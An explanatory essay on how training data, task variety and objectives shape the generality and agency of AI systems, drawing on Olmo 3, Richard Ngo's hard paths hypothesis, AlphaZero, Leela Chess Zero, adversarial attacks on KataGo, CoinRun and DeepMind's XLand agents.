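# Does training data determine how general and how agentic an AI system becomes?

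## What is meant by training data, generality and agency

Machine learning systems acquire their abilities from examples or practice, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. What a machine learning system can do therefore depends heavily on the material it learned from, called its training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, cites evidence that the choice of data in the first stage of training greatly affects both what a system can do and what it tends to do. It is less clear how much the data affects two broader properties, generality and agency. Generality is the ability to do many kinds of task, including kinds the system was not trained on. Agency, or goal-directedness, is the degree to which a system plans and acts to bring about outcomes. A system that only produces output on request, and pursues no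 goal of its own, is a tool.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large mathematical function built from simple units in layers. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets its strength, and together the weights determine the network's output for any input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, training adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and in the process the network learns to detect useful patterns that no programmer specified.

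To do this the training program needs a measure of how bad a mistake is, called the loss. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and its usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. At 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at certainty it is zero. Calculus then shows, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and the program moves each weight a small step that way:

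new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

It repeats the step over batch after batch of examples.

Many tasks have no list of right answers to copy. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system instead acts in an environment, which determines what it can observe, what it can do and how its actions are scored. A reward replaces the loss, and training adjusts the weights to make actions that scored well more likely. A trajectory is the ordered record of observations, actions and results from one run.

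Large language models usually go through both kinds of training, in stages. Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the data from every stage. In pretraining, the models learned to predict text, using up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, computer code and other sources (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has had no further training to make it a good assistant. Mid-training then continued the same prediction task on 100 billion tokens of selected text, with a large share of maths and coding problems.

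Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering, this set held about 2.3 million examples, each containing a request, written-out reasoning and an answer. The developers then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with RL. In RL, for example, the model attempted a maths problem, a program checked its final answer, and training then made correct attempts more likely.

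### What "training data" covers

"Training data" can refer to the content of the material, its variety, the objective that developers apply to it, or whoever produced it. Experiments that change one of these often also change another, so it helps to distinguish them.

The mid-training of Olmo 3 gives fairly clean evidence of how content affects a model, because the design and prediction task stayed the same. The added text came to less than two per cent of what the model had already processed. Yet for the version with 7 billion weights, the average score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 on a group of maths tests and from 19.8 to 31.9 on coding tests. On a mixed group of tests in reading, general knowledge and sentence completion, it rose only from 68.5 to 71.3. The step size followed its own schedule during this stage, so content may not explain the whole gain, but the gain was largest in the subjects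 that the developers had added. The model improved at kinds of task that the added text contained, so it remains an open question whether it became more general.

Variety, or task diversity, is the number of different tasks in training and how much they differ. A bigger dataset is not necessarily more varied. About 753,000 of the Olmo fine-tuning examples come from one maths collection that repeats each problem sixteen times with different solutions, which suggests only about 47,000 distinct problems. Sixteen solutions to one problem add as many examples as sixteen problems with one solution each, but a model may not learn the same thing from both.

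The objective is the score that training raises or lowers, and a single maths problem can be used with several objectives. In pretraining, the model learns to predict every token on the page, including the wording of the question. In fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce a given solution. In RL with a checked answer, it is rewarded for a correct result, however it gets there. Researchers can hold the pretraining fixed and vary what follows. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines three lines of later training that start from the same Olmo 3 base model, one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies RL without fine-tuning first. This comparison still does not isolate the objective, because the developers used different examples for each line.

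It also matters who generates the data. People wrote most of the text used in pretraining. For fine-tuning, the Olmo developers collected questions and had other language models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, write much of the reasoning. In RL the system under training produces its own data. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measured the energy that went into Olmo 3, divides RL into two workloads: a generator produces the model's attempts and a trainer adjusts the weights on them, with generation taking most of the time and energy. The difference from pretraining is visible in what each procedure averages over:

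pretraining lowers the average of −log p over a fixed collection of text

RL raises the average reward over trajectories that the current system produces

In reinforcement learning (RL), the training data depends on the model's weights, so it changes as the model learns. A robot that never opens a door gathers no data about the next room. Once it learns to open doors, it gathers new data without its designers adding any. People still choose the environment and the scoring, and they can steer the process in other ways. For example, the Olmo developers dropped questions that the model already answered correctly too often, since these gave little signal to learn from. Later they extended RL for the larger model from 750 steps to 2,300, with the model making new attempts at the same set of questions, and its score on one test of following precise instructions rose from 47.6 to 68.1.

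A system's training distribution is the full set of examples or tasks it is trained on, together with how often each one appears. How often something appears can matter as much as whether it appears at all. Ettinger and colleagues say Olmo 3 improved on its predecessor in science, maths and code largely because it was trained on a higher proportion of such material, and that the same change slightly lowered its scores on general knowledge.

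An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike anything in the training distribution, but the term means little unless one specifies how the input differs. Suppose developers fine-tune a model to find fractures in X-ray images from one hospital. Images from another hospital's machine may be out-of-distribution in appearance, though the task is the same. A request to plan the patient's treatment is out-of-distribution in task, and success at it would be much stronger evidence of generality.

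### Generality

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguished two approaches to building capable systems. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task it will perform. In the generalisation-based approach, the system can take on new tasks with little or no training on them, because it draws on experience with other tasks. Ngo compared the task-based approach to the use of electricity, a general technology for which engineers still have to design each application. His example of the generalisation-based approach was GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that learned to predict the next word and then set records on several other language tasks with no training specific to them. Humans are another example, since the work they do as adults differs from almost everything that evolution and childhood prepared them for.

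The distinction matters most where data are scarce. Ngo expected the task-based approach to achieve a lot wherever developers could gather enough examples, as with self-driving cars, and perhaps even to cover most of the tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. Running a company seemed harder to learn this way, because there are few chief executives to learn from, RL often needs billions of steps for much simpler tasks, and a realistic simulation would have to include competitors, governments and decades of change. A system that did this job well would probably have learned the necessary skills elsewhere.

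Ngo treated the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because the boundaries between tasks are somewhat arbitrary. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for board games, trained by playing against itself and then faced opponents with other styles of play. One could call this a single task, or two tasks with generalisation from one to the other. Playing against itself and playing against those opponents are very similar, and generalising from there to running a company would be a much larger step.

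In a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo offered three ways to look for generality: whether a system copes with a wide range of environments, whether it picks up a new task from a few demonstrations, and whether it acts coherently over days or months. He thought these were connected. A system can rely on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but not when situations vary widely, examples are few or the task is long. Still, a system can have one of these abilities without another. It might learn a new word game from three examples but lose track of a week-long project. Ngo also counts coherence over time as a trait of agency, so a test made up of long projects partly measures both generality and agency.

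### Agency

It is tempting to think that every system has a goal as soon as it has a loss or a reward. Ngo kept the two apart. A design objective is what designers, or evolution, selected a system to do well at; a goal of the system's own is an outcome that the system itself is trying to bring about. Insects contribute to complex societies with no grasp of what a society is. So the presence of a reward in training does not settle whether the result is an agent, and Ngo proposed six traits to look for instead:

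1. Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. A sophisticated model of physics could leave itself out entirely.
2. Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
3. Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes. A person who keeps a promise simply because it is a promise is doing something else.
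4. Scale: effects that are distant in space or time can change its choice.
5. Coherence: the whole system works towards the plan that it judges best. People with conflicting desires often fall short here.
6. Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change, where a less flexible system would repeat the same pattern.

All six come in degrees, and Filan likened them to sliders. Ngo did not regard the list as complete. He counted a system as an agent if it is high on most of the traits, and he thought it must keep a goal for more than a few minutes, but not forever. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* breaks agency into four features: goals, the capacity to act, awareness of the situation and the capacity to plan. These may sit in separate components, none of which needs to be an agent. Ngo's list omits the capacity to act, which is useful to include because a system can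 plan well but have no means of carrying out its plans.

A calculator probably has none of the six traits. It applies a fixed procedure to whatever the user types, and compares no outcomes.

Ngo rated a satellite navigator as consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers according to congestion, and as having perhaps a little of the other traits. It seems to have those traits unevenly. It searches among many routes, which is a restricted kind of planning, and it finds a new route after a missed turn, which shows some flexibility. Its scale is a single journey. It can do all this without representing itself or the effect of its advice on traffic.

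A question-answering system is harder to score because the label describes what the system does, not how it does it. Ngo thought such a system could lack either planning or consequentialism. It might produce the answer that its training makes most likely, or it might plan only by working through one subproblem after another. It would score much higher if it chose its words for their effect on what the user later believed or did, though an observer who saw only a few answers might not be able to tell whether it was doing so.

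Generality and agency can therefore vary separately:

| | Little agency | More agency |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A calculator | A chess program that searches ahead |
| General | A base language model that continues text on any subject | A language model that carries out varied projects with tools |

The chess program's placement needs a qualification. The program compares many lines of play by where they lead and revises its plan after each reply, so it scores well on planning, consequentialism and flexibility, but only within chess. Its self-awareness and scale are close to nil. *Context-dependent consequentialism* makes the related point that a system need not have a single level of consequentialism. It could choose its chess moves by explicit look-ahead and be less consequentialist elsewhere.

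Training is only one way to move from left to right in the bottom row. Developers can also surround a model with a scaffold, meaning software that feeds it results, gives it tools and calls it repeatedly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes AI agents as models with access to things like memory, a web browser and a computer interface. A scaffold can make the whole system better able to pursue a goal without changing the model's weights, in which case the training data does not fully explain the improvement.

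### Two claims about training

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), Ngo defines the easy paths hypothesis as the view that many training environments would lead to general intelligence. Ngo's hard paths hypothesis is that such environments are rare, even among complex collections of many tasks. The "paths" run through a landscape in which each point is one setting of the weights and its height is the loss, so training moves downhill. An environment might fail to produce a general system because general systems do hardly better in it than narrow ones. Or general systems might do far better, but the downhill path from the starting point might end at a local minimum where narrow skills suffice.

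How rare good environments are also depends on the model and the training method. If the training method always found the global minimum, local minima would not matter. Ngo assumed training methods much like those of 2020 and networks with few built-in biases towards particular solutions, so that what a network learned would depend mostly on its environment. The main evidence offered for the hard paths hypothesis comes from game-playing programs.

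Ngo also argued that agency is a set of abilities that develop only if training selects for them, and that high intelligence alone will not produce them. Others dispute this, and Ngo himself saw arguments on the other side. If he is right, a language model could improve until it answered questions no human can answer and still have none of the six traits.

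## Programs trained on a single game: chess, Go and StarCraft

The main support for the hard paths hypothesis comes from chess, Go and the video game StarCraft. Programs now play all three at the level of very strong humans or far above it, and the first programs to do so could do nothing else. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is a useful example because it learned without any human games and its developers applied nearly the same method to three board games. This makes it fairly easy to see what was general about it and what was not.

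### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017), combines a neural network with a search program. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for every possible move, which serves as a rough ranking of which moves are worth trying, and a value between −1 and 1, which estimates how the game will end for the player to move.

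The search program, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, uses both. It simulates lines of play from the current position, 800 for each move during training. At each step, it favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to positions with high values. The search therefore spends more and more of its simulations on good moves. Suppose 600 of the 800 begin with a knight move, 150 with a pawn move and 50 with something else. The search then gives the knight move a probability of 0.75, even if the network gave it 0.3, and AlphaZero chooses its move according to these new probabilities.

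Training starts from random weights. The program plays both sides of a game to the end, and the rules supply the result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The training program then adjusts the weights to lower this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's value for a position, p is its move probabilities, π is the search's move probabilities, and θ is the network's weights. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. If the player wins from a position the network valued at 0.2, the term is 0.64; if the network valued it at 0.9, the term is 0.01. The middle term is the −log p loss of a language model, except that the target is the search's move probabilities rather than a single correct token. The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the network to fit the quirks of particular games.

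The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, and training makes the network imitate the search. The improved network then makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from without a human having to supply good moves.

AlphaZero's training was large in scale for 2017. For each game, it ran for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, on data from 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi (Japanese chess) or 21 million of Go. The chess program overtook Stockfish, a champion chess engine, after four hours of training. It then played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. The shogi program won 90 of 100 games against the champion program Elmo and lost eight, and the Go program won 60 of 100 against an earlier DeepMind system. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 70 million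 for Stockfish. Much of its strength therefore came from what the network had learned about which moves to examine.

### What carried over from one game to another

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, network architecture and settings for all three games, adjusting only the random noise that made the program try unusual moves, but they trained a separate instance from scratch for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL in games, notes that the method is general across three games, but a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

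That failure supports only limited conclusions, because the chess network's design ruled out transfer to Go before training began. The network takes an 8-by-8 board described by 119 layers of information, and its output covers 4,672 possible moves, while the Go network takes a 19-by-19 board with 17 layers and has 362 possible moves. The chess network couldn't process a Go position unless its input and output were rebuilt. A fairer test would give one network a format that fits several games, train it on some of them and test it on the others.

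There is better evidence for AlphaZero's range within chess. Silver and colleagues had it play matches against Stockfish starting from each of the twelve openings that humans play most often, and it won convincingly from all of them. But AlphaZero had discovered all twelve during self-play and used them often, so these positions were not far from its training distribution.

### Goals inside the game

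Because it searches ahead, AlphaZero meets several of Ngo's criteria for an agent, but only within its game. Its goal is quite specific. The network estimates the outcome of the game under the rules, and training does not depend on the margin of victory or on what happens after the last move.

A human who badly wanted to beat Stockfish might look for a bug in its software or ask for a slower clock. AlphaZero has no move that would do either, and no input from which it could learn that its opponent runs on a computer. Even its resignations followed the experimenters' rule that it give up when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5 per cent. Its 44 million training games of chess contained no information about the world outside chess, but the network could not have received such information anyway. Its lack of wider goals therefore reflects its design as well as its training data.

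AlphaZero's planning also has two sources. Programmers wrote the tree search and supplied the rules it uses to simulate future positions, while training supplied the judgement about which moves and positions are good. One could conclude that AlphaZero plans only because its developers added a planner to a network that reacts to patterns. Checking this requires testing the network without the search.

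### Look-ahead inside a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine modeled on AlphaZero. They used only the part of its network that chooses moves, which plays at a rating above 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site, without any search. The network has 15 layers and handles each of the 64 squares much as a language model handles a token, so researchers can examine the numbers it stores for a given square.

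The team began with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. These were positions where rules of thumb were likely to fail. In each puzzle, the team looked at the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move, which they call the third move.

In one experiment, they ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different best move. They copied the stored numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. When they did this in one of the middle layers for the square where the third move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, which is equivalent to a probability falling from 50 to 13 per cent. The average fall for the most influential of the ordinary squares was 0.55. So the information stored for a square that matters two moves later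 strongly affected the network's choice of present move.

They also found a component that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles, typically larger than the effect of removing the other 4,095. They then trained a small separate model to predict the third move from the network's internal state. It was 92 per cent accurate, compared with 15 per cent when they applied the same method to a network with random weights.

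This is good evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them. The finding may not hold for most positions, because the team chose hard puzzles that Leela had solved. The team also didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play, which would be closer to real search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence that it does. In 609 puzzles with a suitable alternative line, disturbing the squares that mattered for one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was hard to read. The mechanism varied a lot with the type of position.

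So a network can learn some planning from training on a single game. However, Leela's network learned to reproduce the output of a tree search, so every training example already contained the result of planning. A network trained on the same positions with a different target might learn less look-ahead.

### Unfamiliar positions in a familiar game

A network can also compute the right plan and then not follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified which move Leela's network favoured after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The network looked ahead on these puzzles too. But 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers pushed its internal state away from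 caution about the opponent's threats, it solved 72 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong.

To test whether the training objective caused this behaviour, they ran the same puzzles through the search that generates Leela's training targets. The search gave the correct move 93 per cent of its visits on average, so training would have rewarded that move if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. Caution is usually sensible in ordinary games, and the network seems to apply it even in rare positions where it loses. The distribution of the training data, rather than the objective, therefore probably explains the behaviour. The full engine finds the solutions when given enough search.

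Search does not always correct a program's mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that also learned by self-play. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play well by ordinary standards. Its main method was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the ring. The method also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

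A program that learns from its own games mostly trains on positions that its own style of play produces. KataGo rarely met ring-shaped groups of stones this way, so their shape was out-of-distribution even though the rules and the goal were unchanged. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: adding the missing positions to the training data, training repeatedly against new adversaries, and switching to a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped the attacks already known, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring. Adding the right data helped KataGo in particular cases but did not enable it to judge reliably which groups were safe.

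The original training of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, included opponents that learned to exploit its weaknesses. StarCraft is harder than Go in that players act in real time, see only part of the map and choose among a vast number of actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how networks first learned to imitate human games, then played in a league where some agents learned to win in general and others learned to exploit weaknesses in the first group. AlphaStar was eventually rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. The league gave it a wide variety of opponents, but always in the same game, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each of the game's three factions.

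### Ngo's argument for the hard paths hypothesis

Ngo's *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (July 2020) uses all of these games except shogi in its argument. One obstacle it describes is that general systems may do hardly better than narrow ones. AlphaZero's environment is a clear example, because also understanding physics and politics would give a system almost no advantage at chess.

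Ngo described the history of AI as a series of discoveries that tasks seen as hallmarks of intelligence needed less general intelligence than researchers had thought. This happened with chess, then Go, then StarCraft, and each time training produced a system with skills useful only in that environment. Anyone who now proposes a set of tasks that would require general intelligence should therefore explain why they are better placed to judge than the earlier researchers were. In later notes for a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, Ngo again started from grand challenges that AI systems had met while still far from general.

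These programs show that superhuman skill at a difficult game does not require generality, and the failures in Go suggest that it does not even require a sound grasp of the whole game. They are much weaker evidence that good environments are rare. Chess, Go and StarCraft are similar environments, each with fixed rules and one way to win, and researchers trained each network on only one of them. Such training could produce narrow systems even if many richer environments would produce general ones.

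Ngo also argued that training, in games or elsewhere, can only measure how a system does on the tasks it is given, so there is no principled way to reward it for doing well on tasks it has never seen. Developers can add more tasks, but they can't include every task they would want a general system to handle. They can also use regularisation, such as the penalty on large weights in AlphaZero's loss, to help a network cope with new examples of a familiar task. Ngo thought such methods would be useful, but that nobody understood whether they could produce the much broader generalisation that lets humans do mathematics, which they did not evolve to do.

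Humans look like a strong counterexample to all this, since nobody designed the ancestral environment to make them intelligent. Ngo replied that this evidence is subject to an anthropic selection effect, because only generally intelligent beings ask where general intelligence came from. They will always find that their own environment was good enough to produce it, whether such environments are common or one in a trillion. The human case therefore proves that an undesigned environment can produce general intelligence, but it is only weak evidence of how many would.

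We might learn more if we could examine the ancestral environment and find nothing unusual in it. Ngo thought too many of its features could count as unusual: large groups, cooked food, cooperation in hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, the benefits of teaching, dexterous fingers and flexible voices. If general intelligence needed most of these at once, a suitable training environment could be hard to design.

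To get round having only one example, he proposed a thought experiment. An animal species is given as many neurons as a human, but its brain keeps its present size and weight and uses no energy. The brain then evolves for a hundred million years or so, while the body stays fixed and humans don't interfere. Nearly any species would gain some narrow abilities. If easy paths are common, many would also come to do advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws.

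Ngo expected that most would not. Many animals are too solitary to gain much from communication, and many have no limbs suited to complex tools. Others might soon exploit their neighbours so well that further intelligence would bring no advantage.

Nobody can run this experiment, so its result is a guess, and Ngo pointed out a further bias in it. Chimpanzees share most of our evolutionary history, and even distant species share some of it. If general intelligence depends on sexual selection, or on the small capacity of DNA, which may act as a natural form of regularisation, then many enlarged brains might succeed for a reason that would be missing from AI training. A favourable result would therefore support easy paths less than it first seems to, though an unfavourable result would not have this weakness.

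AI developers have an advantage over evolution because they can build in helpful features. For example, systems trained on text do not have to invent language. Ngo accepted this but thought other features would be harder to provide. Even the best video games of the time fell far short of letting players handle objects freely. A system might also need thousands or millions of examples of scientific theories to learn to reason scientifically rather than repeat existing theories. He remained very uncertain about how common easy paths to general intelligence are, and concluded only that people should expect it to take longer than they otherwise would.

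### Replies

In the discussion under the post, one commenter objected that a lack of environments was not what was holding the field back. The commenter argued that nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good simulator, and that researchers already had many environments they had not solved, including old Atari games such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. The commenter added that OpenAI had trained GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, without going through all of its text even once.

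Ngo answered that this was the wrong test, because even an unsolved game is a poor route to general intelligence if a narrow system can solve it. He asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they had 10,000 times as much computing power and algorithms ten years ahead of their own. If not, he argued, environments would become a bottleneck at some point. He conceded that the claim was much weaker for 2020 than for the decades to come. I think the commenter was describing the work then under way, while Ngo was asking where it could lead.

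Five years later, some people expected better RL environments to push AI progress above its existing trend. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) mostly dismissed that argument and expected reasonably steady progress. But steady progress may itself need a steady supply of new environments, so they could still be important even if he is right.

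Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought GPT-3 fell short of general intelligence because transformers, the type of network it used, could not reason properly at any size. He thought a better architecture might become generally intelligent when trained on the same text. To evolve language, a species needs both speakers with something to say and listeners able to understand them, and neither is much use without the other. An AI system avoids this problem by training on human text, and GPT-3 had already picked up many human-like concepts that way.

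Ngo accepted the point about language and edited his post, but he disagreed about architecture. He expected future networks to be more powerful, but thought they would have to learn reasoning through their training tasks rather than have it built in. If GPT-3 had not learned to reason by predicting text, he thought this was probably because the task did not require reasoning. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who shared this view, added that nobody yet knew whether larger transformers would learn to reason from text alone.

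Olmo 3, a later transformer, counts against Byrnes's claim about transformers. Its developers got it to reason through maths problems by adding worked solutions and RL to its text training. They changed the data and the objective together, so this result does not show whether text prediction could have been enough.

Shah also gave the reply that most persuaded Ngo, in a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*. Shah had expected general AI later than many colleagues did, and a central reason was that hard paths seemed plausible. But GPT-3 showed a good deal of generality after training on a single prediction task, so Shah now put more weight on the possibility that a suitable environment would not be very hard to design. Ngo endorsed the summary and agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that the environment mattered less than he had thought. He still saw a likeness to the game programs, since GPT-3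 did so well at language yet arguably could not reason, but he considered this significantly weaker evidence than Deep Blue or AlphaGo.

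## XLand: agents trained on a very large range of games

The single-game programs don't show what more varied training would produce. The simplest way to add variety is to generate new levels of a game automatically. In 2018 a team at OpenAI used this method to measure how much variety an agent needs.

### How many levels an agent needs

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a simple platform game called CoinRun. The agent controls a character that starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin at the right, past obstacles that kill it on contact. The coin is the only reward. They trained agents with a simple network and with a deeper one, either on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels or on an unlimited supply, which came to about two million levels in practice. They then tested the agents on new levels with no further training.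 The table gives the percentage of levels solved.

| Training levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so those with more levels repeated each level less often but got no more practice overall. This is unusually clean evidence that variety matters separately from the amount of data. With 100 training levels, the deeper network solved almost all of them but only two-thirds of the new ones, so it had probably memorised a good deal.

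The network's design also mattered, as the deeper network did about as well with 1,000 levels as the simple one did with 8,000. Regularisation and forcing the agent to take occasional random actions during training helped too. The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In a maze game, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 68 per cent of new ones, and it took 64,000 to reach 98 per cent.

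The following year Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to sixteen games and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on. They also trained agents on levels that always came in the same order, as in an ordinary video game. These agents became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the team shuffled the levels, it found that they had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general.

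These agents faced an easy kind of novelty. Each trained on one game, and the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels, so they were not out-of-distribution. An agent that can play new CoinRun levels is more general than one that has memorised 100 of them, but it still can't play any other game.

### How XLand generates tasks

DeepMind's XLand varies the goal as well as the level. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each task from a world, a game and a set of co-players.

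A program makes each world by laying three-dimensional tiles on a grid, with ramps between floors, and placing cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. A nine-by-nine grid allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. Each player carries one of two types of gadget. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a player for three seconds.

A game consists of one goal for each player. Goals combine simple relations, such as being near, on, seeing or holding something, by means of "and", "or" and "not". For example:

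goal = (I hold a purple sphere AND I am near a yellow sphere) OR (I see an opponent AND the opponent is not holding a yellow sphere)

A game lasts two minutes, or 900 steps. A player earns 1 point for each step at which its goal is true, so its score cannot exceed 900. The agent sees the world from its own position and receives its own goal, but it sees neither the other players' goals nor its own reward. With about 200 relations to choose from, there are more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games. In hide and seek, one of the simplest, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's goal is not to be seen.

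The best strategy in a game depends on what the other players do. For example, if the goal is to hold either of two spheres, an agent should usually go for the nearer one, unless another player is about to take it. The first co-players either did nothing or acted at random. As training went on, DeepMind added its best earlier agents, so the co-players became stronger.

### How the training tasks change

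Most tasks picked at random from such a space are of little use, because the agent either does well already or never scores. The training program tested each candidate task by having the agent play it ten times and comparing its scores with those of a policy that acts at random. It kept the task only if the agent rarely scored high but reliably beat the random policy, and the random policy did badly. For instance, the rules could require the agent to beat the random policy by more than 2 points in every run without ever scoring above 450.

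These thresholds also changed. Several agents trained side by side, each with its own thresholds, and from time to time a clearly better agent's weights and slightly altered settings replaced those of a worse one. DeepMind repeated this process for five generations, with each new generation starting by imitating the best agent of the previous one. Agents in the first two generations earned rewards for reaching a goal and then for undoing it, which encouraged them to explore. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds.

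Stooke and colleagues ran ablations, which are experiments that remove one ingredient of training to measure its effect. They measured the agent's score at the tenth percentile of test tasks, near the bottom of its range. Removing task selection lowered this score by about 65 per cent. Replacing the evolving population with fixed settings lowered it by about 20 per cent, and also swapping the specialised network for a simpler one lowered it by about a further 30 per cent. So which tasks the agent practised, and when, mattered a great deal, and a huge space of tasks was not enough by itself.

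### What the XLand agents could and could not play

DeepMind tested the final agent on 11,746 generated tasks held out of training. The agent scored in every task that a human could have scored in, but this is a low bar because one point out of a possible 900 was enough. Its average of 585 points on 42 hand-designed tasks is more informative.

The hand-designed tasks included hide and seek, capture the flag and king of the hill, none of which had appeared in training. When hiding, the agent moved away from the seeker and often went up a ramp to the far side of a platform. When seeking, it followed the other player closely and rarely lost sight of it. In another task the agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, although its training worlds always had a way up. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked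 up it. DeepMind cautioned that such behaviour often looked accidental, even though it occurred consistently.

The agent failed tasks that needed several ramps. It also fell into a chasm it should have bridged, and could not get out. Its training worlds had contained no inescapable pits, so it had never had a reason to avoid one. When a co-player was programmed to follow it, the agent did not discover that it could lead the co-player to the right floor.

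The successes mostly involved new combinations of familiar parts. The pairing of goals in hide and seek was new, but the agents had often trained to see another player who was pursuing a different goal. The controls, the physics and the vocabulary used to define goals never changed. The tasks were out-of-distribution in their rules and sometimes in their layout, and the agents did worst where the world worked in a way they had not encountered before.

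Broad training also made new tasks easier to learn. Stooke and colleagues trained the agent for another 100 million steps, about half an hour, on some of the hand-designed tasks one at a time. Its average score rose from 39 to 77 per cent of the upper limit. Agents trained from random weights for the same time averaged 9 per cent, and most never scored. During this extra training, the agent also learned to lead the co-player.

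XLand also provides evidence about agency. Its agents pursue whatever goal they receive as input. To test this, DeepMind changed the goal partway through 500 games, which never happened in training, and the agents did almost as well as if they had started afresh with the new goal. In one game with three ways to score, the agent was heading for the third when it saw a yellow sphere. Its internal estimate for the first option jumped, and it changed course. This is flexibility in Ngo's sense, though over only two minutes. RL rewarded these agents for outcomes from the start, so the training objective probably explains why they pursue goals at all, while the variety of goals in training more likely explains why they can pursue so many different ones.

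### An agent that learns between attempts

The XLand agent had to cope with a new task at the first attempt, whereas DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) gets several attempts. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes the version of XLand used for AdA, which has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks and objects that can react with each other. For example, one rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come close together. The environment can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment.

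AdA plays the same task in repeated trials of 10 to 40 seconds, with up to six trials during training. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. Suppose the goal requires a purple cube and there is none. In the first trial, the agent may try several pairs of objects before one reaction produces the cube. In the second, it can fetch the right pair first, and in later trials it can find a shorter route. The weights stay fixed throughout testing, so all of this improvement comes from memory. This is a form of in-context learning, which means learning a task from information in the input without changing the weights.

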